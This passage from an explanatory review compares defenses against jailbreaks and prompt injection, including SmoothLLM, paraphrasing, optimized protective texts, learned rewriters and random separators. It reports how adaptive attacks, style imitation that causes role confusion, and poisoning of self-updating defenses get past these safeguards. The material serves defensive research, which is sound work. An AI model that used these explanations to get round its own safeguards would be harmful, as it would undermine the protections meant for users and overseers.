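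| Jailbreak | Target model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
| Readable text, method A | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| Readable text, method B | Vicuna 13B | 96% | 76% | 70% | 4% |
| Readable text, method C | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 80% | 62% | 30% |

These rates are probably too low for most of the tests. Method C had a different judge, but in the other tests an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, so a 9 counted as a successful defense. The comparison between defenses is more reliable. All three handled strings well, but only back-translation handled most of the readable jailbreaks.

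Back-translation works only if the second model can identify what the answer is about. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work poorly on answers in cipher. Like paraphrasing, it is of little use if the target model would answer the plain request.

### Why readable jailbreaks can survive

A good paraphrase keeps a prompt's meaning, which is what gets the model to answer in many readable jailbreaks. If a prompt sets a harmful request inside a story, the paraphrase will contain the same story and request in different words. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model still gave a harmful answer to both the paraphrased prompt and a copy full of random characters. It refused the back-translated version, which dropped the story.

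*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed combining SmoothLLM's vote with rewrites that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, mainly on the grounds that random character changes harm ordinary answers too much. However, any jailbreak that depends on the prompt's meaning also survives these rewrites.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing on six current open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 readable jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, none of which could be disarmed by removing a short passage. The average attack success rate was 13.3% with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing.

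These increases are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that rewriting generally makes models less safe, but neither method gave any visible protection. Even without a defense, four of the six models refused every prompt, and nearly all the successful attacks were on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. On Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. However, Pratap and colleagues compared 30 combinations of model and defense, and one or two differences this large could arise by chance.

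Earlier results were more favorable. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM halved the success of one kind of readable jailbreak on Vicuna and GPT-4. The source of the prompts may explain the difference. In the 2023 test, a program tuned each prompt to a particular request and model, so the exact wording may have mattered. Prompts that circulate in public have usually been copied and edited by many people, which favors those that still work when reworded.

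### Who seems to be speaking

Some readable jailbreaks do depend on writing style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied how a model decides who wrote a passage, and measured how strongly style affects that decision. According to Willison's summary, models use style as well as the chat template's labels for the user, tools and the model itself.

The researchers took neutral text from the web and placed a copy under each label. They then trained a probe to tell from a model's activations which label a token was under. Because the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label itself.

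Ye and colleagues next labeled messages from real users as tool output. In the four open-weight models tested, the probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and no more than 20% that it came from a tool. The style of a user's message affected the activations about as much as the user label did, and it outweighed the tool label. They call this role confusion.

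The restyling experiment used jailbreaks containing a passage that imitated a more trusted part of the input. The team instructed another language model to reword each passage without changing its content, then tried both versions on six models with 313 harmful requests. With the reworded passages, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's average probability that the passage came from the trusted source fell from 79% to 29%.

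On one of the models, rewriting only the sentence structure cut the success rate from 61% to 26%, while rewriting only the pronouns cut it to 58%. The quality of the passage's argument seems to have mattered little, because absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones.

The probe's reading also predicted which attempts would work. Only 9% of the attempts with the lowest readings succeeded, compared with 90% of those with the highest. Together with the restyling result, this is good evidence that style caused much of the effect, at least for this family of jailbreaks.

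Paraphrasing may therefore stop a readable jailbreak that depends on style, but not one that depends on its story or argument. The drop to 10% doesn't show how well paraphrasing would work as a defense, because the researchers knew which passage was hostile and rewrote only that passage. A rewriter in a real product would have to process the whole prompt without knowing which part was hostile. A general paraphraser might also keep some of the features that make the jailbreak work.

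The tested models date from late 2025. In a later note, Ye and colleagues say leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. They think these models have learned to treat such passages as suspect but still misread the labels. If so, a different imitation could work.

### Costs in meaning, delay and computation

Rewriting changes harmless prompts as well. Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered answer quality by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally answered the user's question instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

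Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect larger losses for complicated prompts with many details. A paraphrasing model that uses less computation may miss more of the details. If a prompt contains code, changing a single character can ruin it.

The table compares the drawbacks Wang and colleagues measured on 80 harmless prompts. The times are for Vicuna 13B on one graphics processor, with answers of up to 300 tokens.

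| Defense | Seconds per prompt | Answer quality, Vicuna 13B (of 10) | Answer quality, GPT-3.5 Turbo (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 6.80 | 8.71 |
| Paraphrasing | 45.4 | 6.69 | 8.43 |
| SmoothLLM | 128.1 | 5.89 | 7.35 |
| Back-translation | 86.9 | 6.34 | 8.60 |

SmoothLLM generates an answer for each copy of the prompt, so ten copies require about ten times as much computation. Response time only about tripled, probably because the processor can work on several copies at once. Back-translation took about twice as long as no defense. Most of the extra time was spent generating the target model's second answer, which only has to show whether the model refuses. When Wang and colleagues stopped that answer after 20 tokens, the total time fell to 49.9 seconds.

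Paraphrasing adds the least time in this table, but users have to wait for all of it because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is complete. Shi and colleagues point out that an input filter can run while the main model is writing, because the product can discard the answer if the filter flags the prompt.

Rewriting only suspicious prompts can reduce these drawbacks. Jain and colleagues also tested a filter that measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It caught nearly all the optimized strings but also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. Refusing that many would be unacceptable, but paraphrasing them would do much less harm. The filter would miss most readable jailbreaks, however, because their text looks ordinary.

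Rewriting prompts can also change the kind of mistake an agent makes. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) counted the tasks that agents failed with and without paraphrasing. With paraphrasing, a Llama-based agent's failures fell from 45 to 23. All 39 refusals disappeared, but wrong results rose from 6 to 22. Some of the new errors may be on tasks that the agent would otherwise have refused, so paraphrasing did not necessarily cause all of them.

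### A rule found by search

People designed the rules described so far, but Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, had a program search for one. They then applied it unchanged to 33 open-weight models. The rule inserts punctuation marks before, after or around words at certain relative positions in the prompt. To find it, the program tested 50 candidate rules on 230 prompts, and recombined and altered the best ones over 105 generations. Unlike SmoothLLM, the finished rule needs only one copy of the prompt.

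A judge scored answers to 22 kinds of jailbreak, along with plain harmful requests, from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). The share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, and the share scoring 2 or less rose from 6.1% to 50.1%. On short harmless questions, where a higher score is better, the average fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. The researchers did not test code, long documents or multi-turn conversations, where stray punctuation might do more damage.

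More than a quarter of the answers to harmful prompts were therefore still seriously harmful. An optimized jailbreak was among those that best withstood the rewrite, with a median score of 8, so optimized text is not always fragile. In a few cases, a model refused the original prompt but answered the rewritten one.

It is also unclear whether the search was necessary, because Reš and colleagues did not compare their rule with the same amount of punctuation in random places, which might have worked just as well. The same judge guided the search and scored the final results, so the rule may partly exploit that judge's biases. They also did not test attackers who know the rule and can design a jailbreak to survive it.

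## Rewriting prompts with a defense that learns or changes

Attackers can test new jailbreaks against a fixed rewriting rule until one works. Researchers have tried to improve on such rules in three ways: optimizing a protective text against known jailbreaks before release, updating a rewriter as attacks arrive, and randomly varying the instructions around the user's text so that attackers can't predict them. All three leave the main model's parameters unchanged.

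### A protective text optimized once

In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), Zhou, Li and Wang search for a short text that makes a model refuse harmful requests even when they come with a jailbreak. The chat software adds this text after the user's message as part of the developer's instructions, so the user can't remove it. The text is 20 tokens long, and like the tokens in a jailbreak string, they are chosen for their effect rather than their meaning.

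The search assumes an attacker who adapts. In simplified notation, it looks for the protective text *s* that solves

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{j}-\log p\big(\text{refusal}\mid A_j(x_j),s\big),\qquad A_j=\arg\max_{A}\ p\big(\text{harmful answer}\mid A(x_j),s\big)$$

where *x*ⱼ is a harmful request and *A*ⱼ is the jailbreak that works best against the current text. Every 50 steps, the program selects the strongest jailbreak again. In between, it replaces tokens in *s* to make a refusal more likely. Zhou and colleagues ran 500 steps on Llama 2 7B with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, then used the finished text on other models too.

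The table shows attack success rates without and with the protective text. JailbreakBench is a standard set of 100 harmful requests.

| Test | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, optimized strings | 58% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| JailbreakBench, machine-written readable text | 82% → 16% | 76% → 6% | 50% → 6% |
| JailbreakBench, handwritten templates | 79% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
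| HarmBench, average of six attacks | 48.0% → 29.6% | 27.2% → 18.5% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

The protective text did little against handwritten templates on Vicuna, although the search for it had used those templates. Paraphrasing lowered the templates' success rate to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the protective text strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, and Vicuna had little safety training.

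The HarmBench results are much weaker, and unfamiliar attacks only partly explain why. On GPT-4, the success rate of the readable-text method used in the search fell from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench. HarmBench covers a wider range of requests, including copyright violations, and scores answers differently, so either difference could be responsible.

Zhou and colleagues also give a bound on how much the benefit could shrink on new requests. If the search uses *n* requests, the probability that the benefit shrinks by ε or more is at most

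$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With *n* = 25, the bound at 95% confidence still allows a loss of about 24 percentage points. Such bounds normally assume that nobody used the *n* requests to choose the text. The program did use them, so the loss could be larger.

When the attacks could adapt to the finished text, their success rate on Vicuna rose only from 16% to 20% for attacks in readable text and from 0% to 1% for attacks using strings. These results are encouraging, but the defense's inventors ran the test themselves and used only two attack methods.

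The protective text made answers to harmless requests slightly worse. On a test of conversation quality scored out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.57 to 5.96, GPT-3.5's from 8.32 to 7.81 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20. Models sometimes mentioned the text in their answers, mainly when the question was short. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest adding it only to longer prompts, but then it would not protect against short jailbreaks.

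Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, mainly study attacks, but they also use their search method, JUMP, for defense. Instead of one protective text, they look for a set *Q* of several. With a refusal as the target, their objective becomes roughly

$$\min_{Q}\ \sum_{x}\ \min_{q\in Q}\ -\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x,q)$$

The inner minimum means that each jailbroken prompt *x* needs only one text in the set that works against it. Hsu and colleagues tested the defense on two 7-billion-parameter models against one method of generating readable jailbreaks. On new requests, the defense reduced attack success, as judged by a safety classifier, from 93% to 72% on Vicuna and from 91% to 80% on Mistral. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters, was less effective, leaving attack success at 86% on Vicuna and 92% on Mistral.

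### A rewriter that updates during an attack

Many automated attackers slightly alter a refused prompt and try again, over and over. A protective text that never changes treats every attempt the same way. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) instead describes a rewriter that keeps learning from these attempts.

The rewriter is a small language model placed in front of the main one. It rewrites the user's latest message, and the main model answers the rewritten version. Before release, the researchers train the rewriter in two stages. It first learns to turn jailbroken prompts back into the plain harmful requests they came from. Then it tries different rewrites and receives a reward based on the main model's answer.

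For a harmless request, let *y* be the main model's answer, *a* a good example answer and *d* a refusal. *S* measures the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$R=S(y,a)-\max\left(\frac{S(y,d)-S(a,d)}{1-S(a,d)},\,0\right)$$

Suppose the example answer and the refusal have a similarity of 0.2. If the main model's answer has similarity 0.8 to the example and 0.2 to the refusal, the reward is 0.8. If the model refuses outright, the reward is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. For a harmful request, *a* and *d* trade places, so a refusal earns the full reward of 1 and the harmful answer earns −0.8.

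After release, the system has no example answers, so it uses the main model's refusals as its signal. If an answer contains any of 208 stock refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make a refusal of that prompt more likely. It makes these updates once every five inputs. The new reward is

$$R_{\text{online}}=S(y,d)-\alpha\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

where *θ* stands for the rewriter's current parameters and *θ*₀ for its parameters at release. The second term discourages it from drifting too far. The system also repeats some of the original harmful and harmless training examples, so that the rewriter doesn't forget them.

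This method learns from failed attacks, unlike the rapid-response filters described earlier, which learn from successful ones. It can therefore adapt before an attacker succeeds, but not if the first attempt works, because it updates only after a refusal.

### Avoiding overfitting to one attacker

An attacker who sends hundreds of similar prompts could push the rewriter's parameters repeatedly in the same direction. Kaneko and colleagues reduce this effect by keeping a running average *v* of past gradients, the directions in which training has moved the parameters. They split each new gradient *g* into a part along *v* and a part at right angles to it, then shrink the first part:

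$$g_{\parallel}=\frac{g\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v,\qquad g'=\lambda\,g_{\parallel}+(g-g_{\parallel})$$

They set *λ* to 0.01. If *v* is (1, 0) and the new gradient is (3, 1), the rewriter uses (0.03, 1). This keeps what is new in the latest attempt and nearly removes what the rewriter has already learned from earlier ones. Removing this damping raised attack success on Llama 3 by 10.9 percentage points, more than removing any other part of the online method.

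The formula shrinks movement along *v* in both directions, so it would also slow down a correction that reverses recent updates. But the running average changes fairly quickly, because each new gradient contributes 20% of it.

### Results on models from 2024

Kaneko and colleagues tested the rewriter on three models and excluded the attack being tested from its initial training. The model they call GPT-4 is GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from July 2024. The other two, also from 2024, are OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion. The attackers could refine their prompts against the defended system, which is a harder test than replaying old jailbreaks.

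The table gives the average share of answers, across attacks, that the safety classifier Llama Guard marked as harmful. There were five attacks on OLMo 2 and Llama 3 but four on GPT-4o mini, because one attack needs access to the model's internals. Retokenization was impossible on GPT-4o mini for a similar reason.

| Defense | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 84% | 94% |
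| Paraphrasing | 64% | 79% | 88% |
| Retokenization | – | 75% | 83% |
| SmoothLLM | 57% | 67% | 73% |
| Back-translation | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Protective text optimized once | 54% | 65% | 68% |
| Learned rewriter, no updates | 43% | 54% | 55% |
| Learned rewriter, with updates | 28% | 35% | 32% |

Updating the rewriter during the attack lowered the attack's success rate by another 15 to 23 percentage points, though roughly three attacks in ten still succeeded. The protective text in this comparison differs from Zhou and colleagues' but follows the same idea.

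Kaneko and colleagues' method had a much smaller advantage over three defenses that use the main model's gradients or activations. The attack success rate was at most 5.3 points higher against those defenses, and in two comparisons it was slightly lower. But those defenses need access to the model's internals, while the rewriter can protect a model that a company can access only through an API.

To check the effect on harmless requests, the researchers measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a good example answer. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. With the updating rewriter, perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini and from 7.2 to 6.3 on OLMo 2. Back-translation raised it to 9.5 and 10.1. The rewriter may have made some questions clearer, although the updates themselves raised perplexity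 by 0.2 on each model. Perplexity doesn't show whether a rewrite dropped a detail that mattered to the user, such as a number or a line of code.

### Learning rules instead of parameters

The defense in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) stores what it learns as written rules. A language model labels the attack method a prompt seems to use. The system then retrieves up to two matching rules and turns them into an instruction for the main model, such as to refuse or to give only a limited, safe answer. If no rule applies, the main model answers normally.

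Another check then rates the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more, the system counts the attack as successful and writes a new rule that describes the jailbreak's structure but not its topic, so a rule learned from a request about weapons can also apply to a request about fraud. The system discards duplicates and keeps at most four rules for each method.

Hu and Hooi report that this substantially reduced the success of four families of jailbreak, including when an attack combined several methods to avoid triggering the rules. They found no increase in false refusals as the rules accumulated. Each test began with no rules, so the results include attacks that succeeded before the system had learned any. But they tested each family separately, in an unbroken series of prompts. That arrangement suits a method that learns one rule per kind of jailbreak, while real traffic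 would mix many kinds with ordinary requests.

If the system initially labels a jailbreak as harmless, it learns nothing from the exchange, even when the later check finds a harmful answer. The jailbreaks that look most harmless could therefore keep working.

### Can an attacker steer the updates?

A defense that learns from its users also learns from any attackers among them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) cites work in which entries planted in an AI agent's memory of past experience compromised its later sessions. The studies of the learned rewriter and the written rules did not test this kind of poisoning.

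The rewriter is most likely to do harm by causing more false refusals. It treats every refusal as correct, so when the model mistakenly refuses a harmless request, the rewriter learns to cause more refusals like it. The list of refusal phrases includes "That information is not available", which a model might also say in answer to an innocent question. An attacker could exploit this by sending harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse until the rewriter makes it refuse similar prompts from other people.

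The same thing could happen without an attacker, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. Kaneko and colleagues' test data had about 2,000 harmful requests and 4,000 harmless ones. If the main model refused 60% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, 1,200 of its 1,240 refusals, or 97%, would be correct. In the service imagined earlier, with 100 harmful requests among 10 million, the same rates would give 60 correct refusals and about 100,000 mistaken ones, so the rewriter would learn almost entirely from mistakes. Repeating the original training examples and penalizing drift should limit the damage, but nobody has measured by how much when harmful requests are this rare.

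Written rules are easier to inspect and delete than changed parameters. But a language model writes each rule after reading the attacker's prompt, so the prompt could influence the wording. Because the rules can only restrict answers, a bad rule would be more likely to block harmless requests than to help a jailbreak.

Developers can prevent users from influencing some of what a defense learns. *GuardrailAgent*, a filter rather than a rewriter, learns attack strategies only from published research. It saves a user's prompt as a candidate example only when its input check misses a jailbreak that its output check then catches. These limits make poisoning harder, but they also prevent the filter from learning from attacks that pass both checks.

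### Varying the instructions at random

Random variation avoids the poisoning problem because the defense doesn't learn from users. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) designed a version for prompt injection in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*. Many applications put separators around the user's text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the separators never change, an attacker can learn them and fake the end of the user's text.

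Their method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, picks a pair of separators at random for each request. The software puts the user's text between them and names the pair in the developer's instructions. Suppose there are *n* pairs and an attack that guesses the wrong pair still succeeds with average probability *p̄*. If a correct guess always succeeds, an attacker who knows the whole list succeeds with probability

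$$P=\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar p$$

Wang and colleagues produced 84 pairs with an average *p̄* of at most 5%, which gives *P* ≈ 6.1%. An unlimited supply of pairs would lower this only to 5%, because most of the risk comes from attacks that work without a correct guess. The formula describes a single attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 6.1% chance each time has about an even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts.

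The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the odds of guessing the separator. With the same list of separators, attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 21% to 95% of the time, depending on how the instructions described the boundary. Long separators made of ordinary keyboard symbols, with explicit labels for the beginning and end, worked best.

Wang and colleagues tested the best separators and wording against 6,000 attack attempts on each of four models. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. The method added only 0.06 milliseconds per request. But they did not repeat this test using the same good pair of separators every time, so the low rates may be due to clear separators rather than random ones.

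A follow-up, *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026), has a similar problem. A separator from a fixed list remains useful to attackers once a model has revealed it, so Dorzhiev and Liu generate a new pair of separators for every request from the time, a session number and a random value. On Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced the success of one attack from 88% to 38%, in 100 attempts with the defense and 100 without. On the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be chance.

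The improvement on Llama more likely came from the new separators being long and clearly labeled, features that Wang and colleagues had already found to work best, than from their being unpredictable. The attack used a text fixed in advance, and the model revealed no separators in any of these runs, so the attacker had nothing to reuse. Using new separators for each request does limit the damage from a leak. When an attack told the model to repeat its separators, the model always complied, but the revealed pair was useless for the next request.

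Random separators leave the user's words unchanged, so they should disturb harmless requests less than a rewriter does. Dorzhiev and Liu had a model rate the answers to 100 harmless requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 5.00 with new separators and 4.96 without any. Scores this close to the maximum can rule out a large loss of quality but not a small one.

### Why random separators do less against jailbreaks

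The agent in Wang and colleagues' test only had to summarize text, so it could safely ignore every instruction inside the separators. A general chatbot can't do this, because the user's instructions are the task. In a jailbreak, the harmful request is already in the user's part of the prompt, and the attacker may not need to imitate the developer. Random separators could still stop jailbreaks that depend on doing so.

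The wider idea is moving-target defense, which *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines as changing a model's configuration or behavior over time so that attackers can't rely on a particular weakness. The survey credits this approach with reducing both attack success and refusals, but lists the computation it requires as a drawback. Another survey, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), describes an algorithm that evolves the system message as a defense.

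How much such changes help depends on how many configurations share a weakness. If a jailbreak works on 10% of them and the system picks one at random each time, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, but 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. If it works on 90% of them, the changes offer almost no protection. Random variation therefore helps most against strings fitted to one exact prompt and least against readable templates that survive changes in wording. It can still make an attack less reliable, so the attacker needs more attempts and the provider has more chances to notice.

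### Little evidence from current models

Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The strongest model Zhou and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and Hsu and colleagues tried their protective texts on two small models from 2023. The learned rewriter has results only for the three models from 2024. Dorzhiev and Liu tested a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but with only one prompt injection. None of the tests included Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

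Results on old models could overstate the benefit of these defenses. Several newer models already refuse most known jailbreaks, so a protective text or rewriter has fewer attacks left to prevent, but it still affects harmless requests. A useful test would need new attacks designed against the complete system, including its filters, and a large sample of ordinary requests to measure how much worse the defense makes the system for honest users.

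## How attackers and defenders respond to each other

A defense can stop every known jailbreak and still fail against the next one, because attackers change their methods when something blocks them. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. Developers also adapt, by blocking the jailbreaks they discover and closing the accounts of people who keep attempting them. A system's exposure therefore depends on how often new jailbreaks appear and how long each one works.

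### Why old attacks are a weak test

Let *S*(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a* against some defense. If *A*ₒₗ𝒹 is the set of attacks in a fixed test and *A* is the set of all attacks that someone could make, then

$$\max_{a\in A_{\text{old}}}S(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A}S(a)$$

A fixed test measures how often known attacks succeed, while a determined attacker can get closer to the highest success rate that any attack could reach. Training on the known attacks can reduce their success rate to zero without lowering that maximum. Suppose that 100 different jailbreaks work on a model and the developer blocks the 40 that are public. A test using those 40 gives a success rate of 0%, but an attacker who draws at random from all 100 still succeeds 60% of the time on the first try and about 99% of the time within five tries.

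OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing, none produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. Systematic variations of established attacks also failed. Searches for new techniques then found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Replaying old attacks would have missed these new jailbreaks, though they may have met a lower standard, since helping with an exploit is easier than completing one.

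A fixed test can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak test for Astra from prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, and it says the earlier models score worse for this reason. If two equally robust models each fail on a random 10% of attacks, a test made only of attacks that beat the older model will show the older model resisting none and the newer one resisting 90%. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap could have the same cause.

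Astra improved against attackers that adjust to its answers over several turns. This is better evidence because OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training, and they differed considerably from the ones it trained on.

### Twelve defenses and their adaptive attackers

The best-known study of this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they chose an attack they expected to work and adapted it, without a tight limit on computing. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attacks sometimes fool the scoring program instead of the model.

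| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model won't follow instructions in it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective text | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | every case tested |
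| MetaSecAlign | Trains agents against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Three separate detectors | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model forget a secret key | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

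The attacks by Nasr and colleagues often did far better than fixed attacks. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. When Zhou, Li and Wang tested RPO, their protective text from the previous section, on HarmBench, six attacks succeeded 16% to 30% of the time on average, depending on the model. Nasr and colleagues reached 98% against RPO on the same benchmark. They saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the prompt-based defenses.

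MELON depends partly on secrecy, because its second run uses an instruction that the attacker isn't supposed to know. An automated attacker that knew nothing about this check still succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew the full design succeeded 95% of the time. Computer security researchers have long assumed that attackers know how a defense works, since designs leak and people can guess them.

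People did even better than the automated attackers. In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. A defense can therefore survive an automated search and still have weaknesses that people will find. These results don't show that a typical person is a better attacker, because they compare hundreds of people with one program.

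With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs broke defenses far more reliably than people could, so researchers got used to testing with programs alone. Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model defenses need to be tested more like ordinary computer systems, where experts design attacks for one particular target. Passing such a test shows that a serious attempt to break the defense failed, but it doesn't prove that the defense is secure.

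The results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the headline figures suggest, because only two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection. The attackers could also tailor their text to each task, so these rates are not evidence of universal jailbreaks.

The attackers also had advantages that outsiders often lack. They could see each detector's confidence score while attacking it, and nobody closed their accounts. Nasr and colleagues deliberately asked whether someone could break each defense, not how much effort it would take. None of the 12 defenses was a full commercial system like Anthropic's, with several classifiers, monitoring and a team that fixes jailbreaks as they appear. The study is strong evidence against trusting published success rates from fixed tests, but weaker evidence about how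 much effort it takes to attack the best-defended products.

The same pattern appears on newer models, but attacks succeed much less often. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and checked every apparent success by a vote of three model judges. Both models resisted most attacks, including nearly all the fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that still worked adjusted to the model's answers. Franco (2026) extended this work to Fable 5.1.

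Training can make a model more resistant to adaptive attacks if the attacks used in training also adapt. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classifiers, only training that kept searching for new attacks gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI's GPT-Red follows this approach.

### What works in each side's favor

An attacker can fail hundreds of times and needs only one jailbreak that works. The attacker can do much of the searching on open-weight models, where each attempt is inexpensive and no company sees the failures, and then try only the finished jailbreak on the target. This saves effort only if the jailbreak also works there, which is far from certain with the best-defended commercial models.

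Automation is making universal jailbreaks easier to find. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, is the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent doing its own research developed attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones. Defenders also benefit from such tools. Anthropic describes an automated system, built by British and American government testers, that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The company says it is using this work to improve its safeguards.

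When the attacker has to search on a hosted model, the company can see the failed attempts and close the account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

$$P=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

With *p* = 1% and *b* = 5%, an attacker with one account has about a 17% chance of succeeding. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. But an attacker who can open ten accounts has about an 84% chance of succeeding with at least one, so bans work much better when new accounts are hard to get.

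According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company looks for unsafe patterns across conversations and can restrict or ban accounts that cross a risk threshold. Businesses that build products on its models can send an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. For Astra, OpenAI also trained a stricter refusal policy that it can turn on for accounts it considers risky, so an attacker's failed attempts can make the model stricter on later attempts.

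Needing only one success is less of an advantage to the attacker when the harmful project has many steps. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, so a jailbreak that works on a single request has limited use. A universal jailbreak weakens this protection, because if it defeats the safeguards on one turn, it will probably defeat them on the next.

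OpenAI therefore tested universal jailbreaks on complete cybersecurity tasks with hundreds of interactions. Its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 graphics processor. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the best jailbreak found and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguises that greatly lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy in Anthropic's tests. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI added more protections.

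That 0% is for one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about, so the problem with old attacks applies here too. Still, the fix removed the jailbreak for every user of the hosted model at once.

Defenders, unlike attackers, also have to keep the product useful. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they get in the way of some legitimate users. It lets these users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model and offers vetted security researchers broader access. Both measures make a strict filter less of an obstacle to legitimate work, though researchers still have to apply for the broader access.

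### How much of the time is a system exposed?

A simple model shows how the speed of fixes affects a system's exposure. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the numbers it needs for a real product. Suppose that working universal jailbreaks appear at random at an average rate *r*, and each one stays open for a time *t* before the developer fixes it. The system is exposed at a given moment if at least one jailbreak appeared within the preceding period of length *t*. The expected number in that period is *rt*. For events that occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of none is exp(−*rt*), so

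$$\text{share of time exposed}=1-e^{-rt}$$

If one new jailbreak appears each month and each fix takes three days, *rt* is 0.1 and the system is exposed about 10% of the time. If each fix takes 15 days, *rt* is 0.5 and the system is exposed 39% of the time. The table shows other combinations, assuming 30-day months.

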